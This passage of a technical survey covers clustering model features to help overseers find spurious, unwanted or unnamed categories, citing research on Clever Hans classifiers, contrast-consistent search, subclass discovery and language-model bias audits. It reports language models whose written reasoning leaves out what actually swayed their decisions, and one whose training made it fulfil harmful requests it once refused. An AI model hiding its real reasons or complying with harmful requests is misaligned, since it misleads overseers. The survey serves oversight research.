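⟨b, ∇L(x; θ_t)⟩ · ⟨b, θ_{t+1} − θ_t⟩

where θ_t stands for the weights at time t and ∇L for the slope of the loss. POLCA adds a correction for curvature. Suppose the weights move 0.1 along one direction, where the slope is −3, and 0.2 along another, where it is +1. The loss changes by −0.3 and +0.2, so the total falls by only 0.1, and the ordinary loss curve hides most of the improvement along the first direction. POLCA adds up these changes over time and clusters the resulting curves separately for each direction.

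Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer by position but missed the skill of carrying a 1. In the best cluster, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in POLCA's best cluster. POLCA had more chances to find a good cluster, because it makes a new clustering for every direction. But a cluster in which 90% of the tokens involved a carry already appeared along the second direction, so luck is unlikely to explain the result.

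Carrying already had a name, and the researchers knew to look for it. They also trained a small model on English Wikipedia, and its clusters were mostly grammatical. One contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them. The automatic labels used only parts of speech, which would have biased them towards grammatical descriptions whatever the clusters contained.

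The two models had 9 million and 40 million parameters. Kangaslahti and colleagues say that larger models would need a way to choose the directions that takes less compute, and that saving the model often enough during training may not be feasible. An overseer who has only the finished model can't use POLCA.

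## Clusters that follow spurious or unwanted structure

Suppose k-means divides photographs of horse riding into two clusters, and the division has nothing to do with the horses. There are three possible explanations, which are easy to confuse:

- The division is an artefact of the algorithm. The vectors form a single even cloud, and k-means cut it in half because it had a centre to spare.
- The division is spurious. The photographs in one cluster have a watermark, and the model uses the watermark to recognise horses because the two went together in its training data.
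- The division is unwanted. One cluster shows women riding and the other shows men. The difference is real and the model represents it, but the people who use the model don't want its output to depend on it.

A cluster fails to show what the model has learned only if it is an artefact. The watermark cluster may be what an overseer most needs to see, because the model will probably do badly on horses without a watermark. But nothing in the feature space marks a watermark as spurious or the sex of a rider as unwanted. People have to judge that once they have recognised what the cluster is.

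### A classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a real case of this kind. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions. The researchers studied a deep network and a Fisher vector model, an older type of image classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. Both classifiers recognised horses well in the usual tests.

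Instead of feature vectors, they clustered heatmaps, which show how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's score. Their method for making heatmaps, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the score and passes it back one layer at a time:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_h z_hj) R_j

Here R_j is neuron j's share of the score, and z_ij is what neuron i contributed to neuron j. If a neuron's share is 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs get 4 and 2. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixels' shares add up to the score.

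The full procedure, called SpRAy, has four steps and an optional fifth:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horse pictures.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group them with spectral clustering, which links similar heatmaps in a graph and looks for parts of the graph with only weak links between them.
4. Check the graph's eigenvalues, a list of numbers that reflects how it falls apart. A large jump from one to the next indicates well-separated clusters, which a person then inspects.
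5. Plot the heatmaps in two dimensions to see the groups.

For the Fisher vector model, the horse pictures fell into four clusters. In one, the heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, and in another they highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the other two, which separated upright pictures from wide ones, they highlighted a copyright tag near the edge. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which had gone unnoticed because people rarely look through a whole dataset.

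Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures to check that the classifier used the tag. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly lowered the Fisher vector model's score for "horse" but hardly affected the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the clusters because they show that the tag itself changes the output.

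The deep network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make each picture square, which for aeroplanes was usually plain blue like the sky. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. SpRAy revealed it, and changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

Heatmaps have an advantage over feature vectors here, because every heatmap describes a decision the model made. But they show only where in the image the evidence for that decision is, not what the evidence is. If a classifier recognised some horses by colour and others by shape, both sets of heatmaps would highlight the horse. The method also needs a decision to explain, and in this study the decisions were about classes that already had names.

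The clustering can also produce artefacts. It split the tag into two clusters, and a person had to see that they belonged together. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which extends SpRAy to larger datasets, calls the number of clusters a critical decision. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that Lapuschkin and colleagues gave no explicit reason for choosing spectral clustering over other algorithms.

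### Images that are similar for the wrong reason

Spurious structure can also enter the feature space before anyone trains a classifier. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used BiLRP, an existing method that extends heatmaps to pairs of images. It shows which parts of two images make their feature vectors similar. They applied it to PubMedCLIP, a network pretrained on medical images, using 2,597 chest X-rays without COVID-19 from one source and 535 X-rays from a mixed collection about the disease.

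Scans of two COVID-19 patients had similar vectors, but largely because both scans had writing on them. A cluster of such scans could be almost pure, so neither purity nor NMI would reveal the problem. A classifier trained on these features had a balanced accuracy of 88.6% overall, but in the mixed collection it wrongly flagged 40% of the scans without COVID-19.

General-purpose encoders had similar weaknesses. CLIP's features relied on logos when comparing garbage trucks. When the researchers added a logo to every picture, the accuracy of a classifier built on these features fell from 85.0% to 80.5% on eight kinds of truck. In photographs of fish, the features of two self-supervised encoders, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, responded mostly to the people. When every fish picture included people and the classes were balanced, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for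 BarlowTwins.

Kauffmann and colleagues mostly blame the training method rather than the data. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to match different crops of the same picture, and a person in the centre appears in most crops, so the models can match them using the person alone. An overseer who clustered these fish pictures might well get groups based on people. Those groups would correctly show what the encoder responds to but would be a poor guide to fish.

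### Searching for truth in a language model

In language models, the best-known test of this problem began as an attempt to find one particular category, true statements, without any labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, or CCS. Each question becomes a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). CCS takes the model's activations for both and subtracts the average of all the "Yes" texts from one and the average of all the "No" texts from the other, so that the final word doesn't dominate. It then trains a linear probe p, which turns an activation vector into a probability that the text is true, to minimise

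[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second rules out giving every text 0.5. CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%.

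The hope was that few things in a model besides truth would satisfy these two conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies them perfectly. Take any such property h, for example whether the question contains the letter q, with h = 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let the probe output p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The loss is then

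[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

A second theorem covers imperfect probes, using a version of the loss that treats high and low probabilities alike. Given any probe and any other way of dividing the questions in two, another probe produces that division with exactly the same loss. Replacing the original probe's probability p with 1 − p for both texts of every question on which the two divisions disagree gives this second probe.

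These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. So Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, mostly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They added a distraction to the prompts and checked whether CCS and k-means still found the right answer. They ran k-means with two clusters on the differences between the two activation vectors in each pair.

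| Task | Distraction | k-means | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | "Banana" or "Shed" at the end, at random | Followed the word, 50% accurate on the review | Followed the word in many runs |
| Is a film review positive? | The opinion of a character, Alice, chosen at random | Followed Alice | Followed Alice |
| What is a text about? | Earlier examples in which Alice answers wrongly about companies | Mostly found the true topic | Followed Alice on companies in almost half of the runs |

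Accuracy of 50% is chance, so adding a meaningless word completely removed the review's sentiment from the result. The activations still represented the sentiment, but the word had become more prominent. CCS runs that differed only in the probe's random starting weights sometimes found different features. Another method, which divides the texts along the direction of greatest variance, behaved much like k-means throughout.

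K-means still identified a text's topic well with "Banana" and "Shed" in the prompts, because the topic was more prominent than the added word. Distractions also had less effect on a model with extra training to follow instructions. Its clusters clearly followed Alice's opinion only when the prompt repeated it several times.

All of these are failures for someone looking for truth. But Alice's opinion may be a real find for an overseer looking for whatever the model represents, since tracking who believes what helps a model predict text. The overseer could still easily misname the cluster. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the cluster might depend only on whether Alice's word and the answer word were the same.

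### Replies and later tests

"Banana" affects the result even though both texts in a pair end with the same word, which should cancel when one vector is subtracted from the other. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that a model can represent combinations of features, so the word can change how far apart the two answers are.

For example, suppose that along one axis the "positive" and "negative" versions of a prompt are 5 units apart when the prompt ends in "Banana" and 3 units apart when it ends in "Shed". Subtracting the average difference, 4, leaves +1 for every "Banana" prompt and −1 for every "Shed" prompt. If the right answer shifts the difference by only ±0.6 along another axis, k-means will group the prompts by their last word rather than by the right answer.

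Their remedy uses clustering to remove the distraction. They average the two vectors in each pair, which should hide which answer is right, and cluster these averages with the density-based algorithm HDBSCAN. They then subtract the average separately within each cluster. In the example, that takes 5 from the "Banana" prompts and 3 from the "Shed" prompts, so only the ±0.6 remains. On film reviews, with the language model Mistral-7B, the accuracy was:

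| Distraction | Method | Usual preparation | Averages subtracted within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random word | Direction of greatest variance | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's opinion | Direction of greatest variance | 68% | 69% |

Probes trained with labels scored 94% with the random words and 85% with Alice's opinion. The remedy recovers much of the loss in three of the four cases. It works best against a distraction that forms clean clusters of its own, as two random words do.

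Laurito and colleagues also found the original problem less severe than Farquhar and colleagues had. With Mistral-7B, only a few CCS runs followed Alice's stated opinion, and with three models they couldn't reproduce the result about companies. However, their remedy didn't reduce the effect of the prompt's wording. On a set of tricky factual claims, the direction of greatest variance gave 66% accuracy with a plain prompt and 79% with a prompt that asked for a literal reading, whether or not they used the clusters.

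Another reply, which Farquhar and colleagues attribute to Burns, is that only a few features behave like truth, so one could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and each of these sets of beliefs is about as consistent as the truth. I think they are right, but such a list would still be useful to an overseer who isn't looking for truth in particular.

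Later methods also depend on prominence. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. To show its limits, the researchers made pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They asked the model only which poem was better, and the method did no better than chance. A method like this can miss even a simple distinction if the model doesn't connect it with the question.

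Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B. In school mathematics problems, they added a distracting feature to one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the feature was a character agreeing with the solution, less than 5 when it was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change of tense.

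They also used statements that a fact-checking website had collected from politicians and others, each marked for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked which statements were correct, almost every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. An overseer who treated these labels as the model's view of the facts would be badly misled.

Rare categories were also hard. The researchers trained the methods on sequences of computer commands, of which 99% or 100% were safe, then tested whether they ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. None of the methods that learned from these sequences scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on an unrelated task, labelled comparisons of numbers, scored 0.87 on a larger model but only 0.67 on the 8B model.

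Combining many probes, or adding some labelled examples from an easier task, helped in some cases but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people use these methods when they have no labels to check the results against.

### Clusters of people

A protected attribute, such as sex or skin colour, differs from a watermark because it is a real property of the person. *Metric Embedding Sub-discrimination Study* (Furlong, O'Brien and colleagues, 2021) clustered the vectors of a face-recognition network trained only to place pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people far apart. The study ran k-means with two clusters on sets of 100 faces, for instance 50 men and 50 women.

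The clusters matched the researchers' labels 99.3% of the time for both gender and skin tone (dark or pale), and 94.1% for age (young or old). When the researchers clustered faces without singling out one attribute, the faces always split by skin tone with two clusters, and by skin tone, gender and age with eight. In separate sets of pictures of a single person, k-means could detect thick-framed glasses (97.2%) and beards (95.8%), but not moods.

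These figures are probably too high for ordinary collections of faces, because the researchers chose the pictures by hand and forced each attribute into two groups. The order in which the attributes appeared is more informative. Skin tone appeared first, when there were only two clusters, so it accounts for some of the largest distances in the space. A face-recognition system uses those same distances to decide whether two pictures show the same person. Skin tone therefore affects the network's decisions, and the network probably confuses strangers with similar skin more often than strangers with different skin.

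Text can produce similar groups. *What's in a Name?* (2019) applies k-means with 12 clusters to word vectors for the names of people in online biographies. Six clusters contained mostly names that the researchers classed as white, and three contained mostly names they classed as non-white. Two clusters were mostly female and one was mostly male. The vectors had no labels for race or gender. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026) argues that removing such attributes from the input is not enough, and that audits should examine unsupervised representations directly.

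However, a model can have information about an attribute even when its features don't cluster by it. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tests whether classifiers can predict patients' race from the feature vectors of several models. A nearest-neighbour classifier was close to random for almost all the models, but a small neural network could still predict race. k-means also relies on distance, so it would probably miss race in these vectors, even though a network that takes them as input could use it.

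Training can partly remove an unwanted attribute from the features. *DualFair* (2023) describes a training method for tables of personal data and tests it on a well-known set of census records. With an ordinary self-supervised method, people of the same gender lay close together, and a simple classifier could predict gender from the vectors very reliably. After training with DualFair, the classifier's score fell to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. But someone has to specify which attribute to remove, so the method can't deal with an unwanted category that nobody has noticed. When the category is known, the method also hides the cluster that might have alerted an overseer to it.

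### How pseudo-labels entrench an error

Training a network to predict cluster numbers can make a mistaken cluster look real. The training rewards the network for telling the clusters apart, so their vectors move further from each other. A second round of clustering then finds the same groups, now more clearly separated.

For example, numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 form no groups, but we can still split them into two clusters at 0.5. If we then move every point halfway towards the centre of its cluster, as a simple stand-in for training, the lower half runs from 0.125 to 0.375 and the upper half from 0.625 to 0.875, with a gap between them. The average silhouette, which measures how well separated the clusters are, rises from 0.63 to 0.83, and a second round raises it to 0.92.

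Even a cut that k-means would have moved can become permanent in this way. If someone cuts the original numbers at 0.3, the groups' centres are 0.15 and 0.65, so k-means would move the boundary to 0.4 and then on towards 0.5. But after one round of training, the groups run from 0.075 to 0.225 and from 0.475 to 0.825. A boundary at 0.4 now falls in the gap between them, so k-means leaves the groups as they are.

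Researchers have measured a similar effect, which they call confirmation bias, when a network's own predictions serve as its pseudo-labels, as in Lee's original method. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with human labels for only 500 or 4,000 images. When a network predicted the wrong class for an unlabelled image, training on that prediction made it more certain of the wrong answer.

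They tested two remedies. One, mixup, blends pairs of images along with their labels. A picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label that is 70% "cat" and 30% "dog", which discourages the network from becoming overconfident. The other makes sure that at least 16 of the 100 images in each training batch have human labels. With 500 labels, a batch would otherwise contain only about one. The error rates were:

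| Training method | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels alone | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

With 500 labels, a network trained on the labelled images alone had an error rate of about 44%. The set-up differed slightly, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that uncorrected pseudo-labels raised the error rate. With 4,000 labels they clearly helped, since training on the labelled images alone gave an error rate of about 19%.

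*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also reports that confirmation bias gets worse with fewer labels, and that the accuracy of the earliest pseudo-labels matters most. Its method takes these pseudo-labels from clusters, which improved the final result. So clusters can also reduce confirmation bias if they are more accurate than the network's first predictions.

These experiments used known classes, so the researchers could tell which pseudo-labels were wrong. An unnamed category has no correctly labelled examples to add to each batch, which rules out one of the two remedies. The other, mixup, works with any labels but can't correct them.

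Image generators that receive cluster numbers could also entrench errors. If a watermark is common in one cluster and rare in the others, a generator can learn to add it whenever it receives that cluster's number. Guidance strengths above 1 exaggerate the number's effect, so the watermark would probably be more common in the generated images than in the real ones. Clustering the generated images would then show a more distinct group than the real images contain.

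An overseer can avoid the loop by clustering the features of a network whose training involved no clusters. This rules out encoders trained with prototypes, such as SwAV and DINOv3. Sharp clusters in their features may come partly from that training, even if the overseer runs k-means only once.

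## Testing whether a cluster is a distinction overseers have missed

Researchers can test whether clustering reveals missed categories by withholding the labels for a known category, running the clustering, and checking whether any cluster matches it. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) did this in *No Subclass Left Behind* with classifiers for birds, handwritten digits, faces and skin lesions.

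### Subclasses hidden from a classifier

Each classifier learned to separate two broad classes, which contained subclasses that weren't in the training labels. In the bird pictures, the classes are water birds and land birds, and 95% of the birds appear against a matching background. A classifier can do well by relying on the background, but then it misclassifies water birds on land. In the face pictures, the task is to tell blond people from everyone else, and only 6% of the blond people are men.

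The method, GEORGE, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier in the usual way and take the feature vectors from its second-to-last layer.
2. Cluster the vectors separately within each class.
3. Train a new classifier f to keep its loss low on whichever cluster c it handles worst:

min_f max_c (average loss of f on cluster c)

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so a classifier can neglect a small group at little cost.

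The classifier's own features are a good place to look for such groups, because its answer depends only on those features. If two subclasses had exactly the same distribution of features, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that their features are distributed differently, though they may not form separate clumps.

In early trials, k-means often missed small clusters even when they were well separated. Sohoni and colleagues therefore split the data into more clusters than seemed necessary and filtered out the spurious ones with a rule based on the silhouette. The best-matching clusters did at least this well:

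| Hidden subclass | Share of its class | Share of the cluster in the subclass | Share of the subclass in the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 8 (made rare on purpose) | 1.2% | 54% | 74% |
| Water birds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% |
| Land birds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% |
| Benign lesions, no coloured patch in the picture | 48% | 99% | 59% |
| Benign lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 77% | 92% |
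| Blond men | 6% | 14% | 88% |

These clusters appeared in every run, except those for the digit 8 (80% of runs) and biopsies (70%).

An overseer could still miss some of these subclasses. If they looked at 20 random pictures from the cluster with most of the blond men, about three would show men, compared with about one in 20 pictures of blond people overall.

The clusters were nevertheless useful for retraining. Accuracy on the worst subclass rose from 63.3% to 76.2% for birds, from 93.9% to 95.7% for digits and from 40.3% to 53.7% for faces. For faces, training with the true subclass labels gave 89.3%, so retraining with the clusters produced only about a quarter of the possible gain. The lesion classifier didn't improve with either the clusters or the true labels.

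The problem with the face images came from the classifier's features. When Sohoni and colleagues instead clustered features from BiT, a pretrained image encoder, blond men made up 93% of the best cluster, and accuracy on the worst subclass reached 87.3%. On the other three datasets, BiT's features worked less well than the classifier's own.

GEORGE also found subclasses that weren't in the original labels. In 60% of runs it split the digit 7 into two styles of handwriting. It also found the biopsy subclass in the table. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.957 on lesions overall but 0.875 when the benign examples were ones that had needed a biopsy. The researchers could identify this cluster because the dataset recorded which lesions had needed a biopsy, but there is no such record for a category nobody has named.

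### Planted errors

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger test, with 1,235 cases built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case, a classifier did badly on a group the researchers knew about. The group was rare, had many wrong labels, or lacked a cue that usually went with the class. For example, a classifier may detect collapsed lungs by the chest drain used to treat them, and so miss untreated patients.

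Domino takes feature vectors from an encoder trained on inputs paired with text, such as CLIP, and fits groups j that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) P(zᵢ | j) [P(yᵢ | j) P(ŷᵢ | j)]^γ

Here zᵢ is an input's feature vector, yᵢ its true label and ŷᵢ the classifier's prediction. With γ = 0 this is an ordinary mixture of Gaussians. A larger γ favours groups in which the classifier makes the same kind of error. Domino then picks the phrase whose text vector best fits each group.

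The method found the planted group in 36% of cases, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. For photographs, its top phrase was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of group.

The classifier's own features were usually worse than CLIP's for finding these groups. On photographs, using them instead of CLIP's lowered the share of correct members among a group's top ten by nearly 15 percentage points. The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on a misleading cue. A classifier that uses chest drains as a cue has to represent them, but one that fails on a rare group may not distinguish that group from others. Domino's groups can therefore reflect distinctions that a model fails to make, rather than categories it represents.

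Later methods improve on Domino. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports better precision than existing methods on all three types of group, using 886 public cases from the Domino project. *HiBug2* (2025) reverses the order by generating visual attributes first and then searching for combinations with many errors. The resulting groups are easier to understand, but the method can't find a category that has no name at the start. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which also works with concepts, still uses Domino, GEORGE and plain k-means as baselines.

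### Unlabelled behaviour in language models

For language models, the closest equivalent is to look at what changed during training. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studied OLMo 2 7B before and after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For each test prompt, the researchers ran the old and new models' answers through the old model and took the difference between their average activations. They did the same for the preferred and rejected answers in each training example, then clustered the prompts and training examples by the similarity of these differences.

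One cluster contained harmful requests that the old model had refused and the new one fulfilled, along with training examples that rewarded such compliance. Other clusters reflected changes in formatting and longer greetings. The researchers already knew about the harmful behaviour, so this wasn't a blind test. They also don't claim that the clusters alone would have revealed its trigger, an added instruction about form, such as a word limit.

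A separate experiment confirmed that the training data were responsible. The researchers used known examples of the behaviour to rank all 378,000 training examples, removed the top 30,000 and retrained the model. Harmful answers fell by 63%. This supports the ranking, but they didn't test any individual cluster by removing its examples and retraining the model.

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) starts from the training examples alone. For each of 5,000 examples, Rosser computed how it would change the model's weights, then broke these changes down into 500 shared directions, called atoms. An example can have several atoms, so the atoms don't partition the examples. The clearest atoms followed the type of task, such as arithmetic or grammar correction, rather than the topic. One captured a habit of replying "Please provide the input" when an instruction was incomplete.

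Groups in the training data can also teach a model something nobody intended. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13. The model called the equation incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. They traced similar failures in an open model to accidental patterns in its training data. Their search doesn't use clustering and needs a description of the bad behaviour, but the patterns are the sort an overseer would hope clustering could reveal.

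Researchers sometimes leave clusters unnamed. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses k-means to divide sentences of a model's reasoning into 12 clusters. The clusters matched labels for what each sentence does only weakly (normalised mutual information of 0.131), so the paper refers to them by number. One cluster was more common around the point where the model commits itself (14.0% of sentences) than in comparison sentences (5.9%). This suggests that the cluster is related to behaviour, but it doesn't show what the cluster represents or whether the model uses it.

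### From a cluster to a category

An overseer who finds a promising cluster can put it through a series of tests, starting with the cheapest:

| Test | Explanation it helps rule out |
|---|---|
| Repeat with new random seeds and new inputs | The cluster is an accident of the starting point or the sample |
| Compare with control clusterings | The same method finds equally good clusters where there is nothing to find |
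| Ask people to pick out new members | The pattern exists only in the eye of whoever named it |
| Change only the supposed category in the input | Something that usually accompanies the category causes the behaviour |
| Change the activations | The model carries the distinction but doesn't use it |

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* includes an example of the first test. The researchers trained their small sparse autoencoder five times with different seeds, and on average 93.3% of its categories matched between runs. An earlier study found a match of about 30% for large sparse autoencoders. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that a boundary is real.

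Controls can come from an untrained network or from shuffled data. *FailureScope* (2026) clusters tasks largely by which language models fail them. To test the clusters, the researchers shuffled each model's passes and failures across tasks 1,000 times, kept the original cluster labels, and found that the labels fitted the shuffled data much worse.

Shuffling the data but keeping the original cluster labels is too weak a control, because the algorithm chose those labels to fit the unshuffled data. Suppose k-means splits numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 into two halves, with an average silhouette of 0.63. If we shuffle the numbers but keep the labels, the silhouette falls to about 0, so the split looks highly significant. But running k-means again on the shuffled numbers gives 0.63 again. A fair control therefore repeats the whole clustering on each shuffled copy.

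### Clusters that pass by luck

With hundreds of clusters, some will pass any test by chance. Suppose an overseer tests 400 clusters by asking people which of two images belongs, with 20 trials per cluster. For a meaningless cluster, each answer is a coin flip, so the chance of at least 15 right answers is

P(X ≥ 15) = Σ C(20, x) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.021, summing over x = 15 to 20

If all 400 clusters were meaningless, about 8 would still reach 15.

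The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of any false alarm by the number of tests. For a 5% risk across 400 clusters, the threshold is 0.05/400 = 0.000125 per cluster. The chance of getting 18 or more answers right by guessing is 0.0002, which is above the threshold, and the chance of getting 19 or more is 0.00002, so a cluster needs at least 19 right answers to pass.

This strict threshold also rejects many real categories. If people recognise a category 90% of the time, they have only a 39% chance of getting at least 19 of 20 right. A better procedure uses the lower threshold to make a shortlist, then tests the shortlist with new images. If 40 of the 400 clusters are real and people recognise each of them 90% of the time, the expected results are:

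| Procedure | Real clusters accepted | Meaningless clusters accepted | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 40 | 7 | 8,000 |
| 19 of 20 | 16 | Fewer than 0.01 | 8,000 |
| 15 of 20, then 31 of 40 with new images | 39 | Fewer than 0.01 | About 9,900 |

The threshold of 31 applies the same correction to the roughly 47 clusters on the shortlist. The new images are essential because a cluster that did well on the first set by chance would otherwise still benefit from that result.

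The correction for multiple comparisons should count every cluster the overseer tried. Someone who clusters ten layers with five seeds each has 20,000 clusters, and the correction then requires 20 right answers out of 20. Testing only the most promising clusters doesn't avoid this if the overseer used the same answers to choose them.

People can easily recognise a cluster and still explain it wrongly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), different people formed different hypotheses about the same group of errors. Even when a description fitted most of the images in a group, the classifier didn't necessarily do badly on all images of that kind. So a description has to predict correctly what happens on new inputs.

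### Editing the input

Researchers can test the description of a cluster by editing inputs. If a model's decisions depend on the category described, changing only that category should change some of the decisions. Pasting a copyright tag onto a photograph of a car was a simple edit of this kind.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated such edits for language models that judge job candidates, loan applications and university applicants:

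1. Group the applications into ten clusters with k-means. A language model reads three from each cluster and suggests attributes that might affect the decision.
2. For each attribute, write two versions of an application, one that emphasises the attribute and one that removes or reverses it. A second model discards attributes whose edits also change something else. This removed 42% of them.
3. Give both versions to the model under test and compare its decisions.
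4. Drop attributes that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed. The rest are influences that its written reasoning mostly leaves out.

McNemar's test counts only the pairs in which the edit changes the decision. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, the edit turns 50 rejections into approvals and 20 approvals into rejections. If the attribute had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 times in 10,000. The approval rate rises by (50 − 20)/1,000, or 3 percentage points. Arcuschin and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of attributes.

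In one study, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence said the applicant belonged to a minority religion rather than a majority one. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Two Gemma models favoured formally written loan applications by 3.3 and 4.4 points. QwQ-32B favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish by 4.0 points, although the job description didn't mention languages.

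Earlier manual audits hadn't covered writing style or Spanish, so the search found influences that people had overlooked. But the clusters only provided varied examples. A language model suggested the attributes, so the method can't test a category that the model doesn't suggest. The edits can also bring in other differences. For example, a woman's name may affect a decision partly because of the occupation in the rest of the application.

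A complementary test changes everything except the supposed category. Murray and colleagues wrote 20 rewordings of each prompt that had caused a failure and sampled 100 answers to each. The failures became only slightly less common, so they didn't depend on the exact wording.

### Intervening on the activations

Editing the input can affect a model in many ways at once, so changing the activations is a more direct test of whether the model uses what the cluster seems to capture.

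Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, clustered 500 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions. They described every answer in two ways. One vector recorded its meaning. The other recorded how strongly each internal feature, active while the model read the question, raised or lowered the scores of the answer's words. The features came from transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders. The clustering minimises

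H(C) + β[γ D_meaning + (1 − γ) D_mechanism]

H(C) is the entropy of the cluster sizes, which penalises having many clusters. The two D's measure how much the answers in a cluster differ in meaning and in the features behind them. β sets the granularity of the clusters, and γ sets the balance between meaning and features.

Some clusters reflected distinctions one would not expect from the question. When asked who sang a certain song, the model named many different artists, but three clusters grouped the answers mainly by style, such as whether they put the song title in bold, rather than by artist.

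To test a cluster, Cho and colleagues took its most typical answer and the 5 or 10 features with the strongest effects on that answer. They then changed each feature's activation h by

Δh = ε · sign(a) · h

where a is the feature's effect on the answer and ε is the strength of the intervention. At ε = 1, features that favour the answer double, and at ε = −1 they disappear. If the features matter to the whole cluster, the scores of its other answers should rise with ε. At one typical setting, the average changes in score were:

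| Source of the features | ε = −1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters by meaning and mechanism | −1.80 | −0.63 | −0.13 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Clusters by meaning alone | −0.38 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.05 | −0.51 |
| One random answer from the joint cluster | −1.13 | −0.45 | −0.09 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

The joint clusters behaved as predicted. For clusters based on meaning alone, strong changes in either direction lowered the scores, as if the changes merely disrupted the model. Answers can evidently mean the same thing but depend on different features.

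Two things weaken this result. The correlation between ε and the change in score was only 0.20 to 0.39 for the joint clusters, so the prediction often failed for individual ones. The joint clustering also used the same feature effects that the intervention then changed, which gave it an advantage over clustering by meaning. A stricter test would check whether amplifying one cluster's features raises its own answers more than other clusters' answers.

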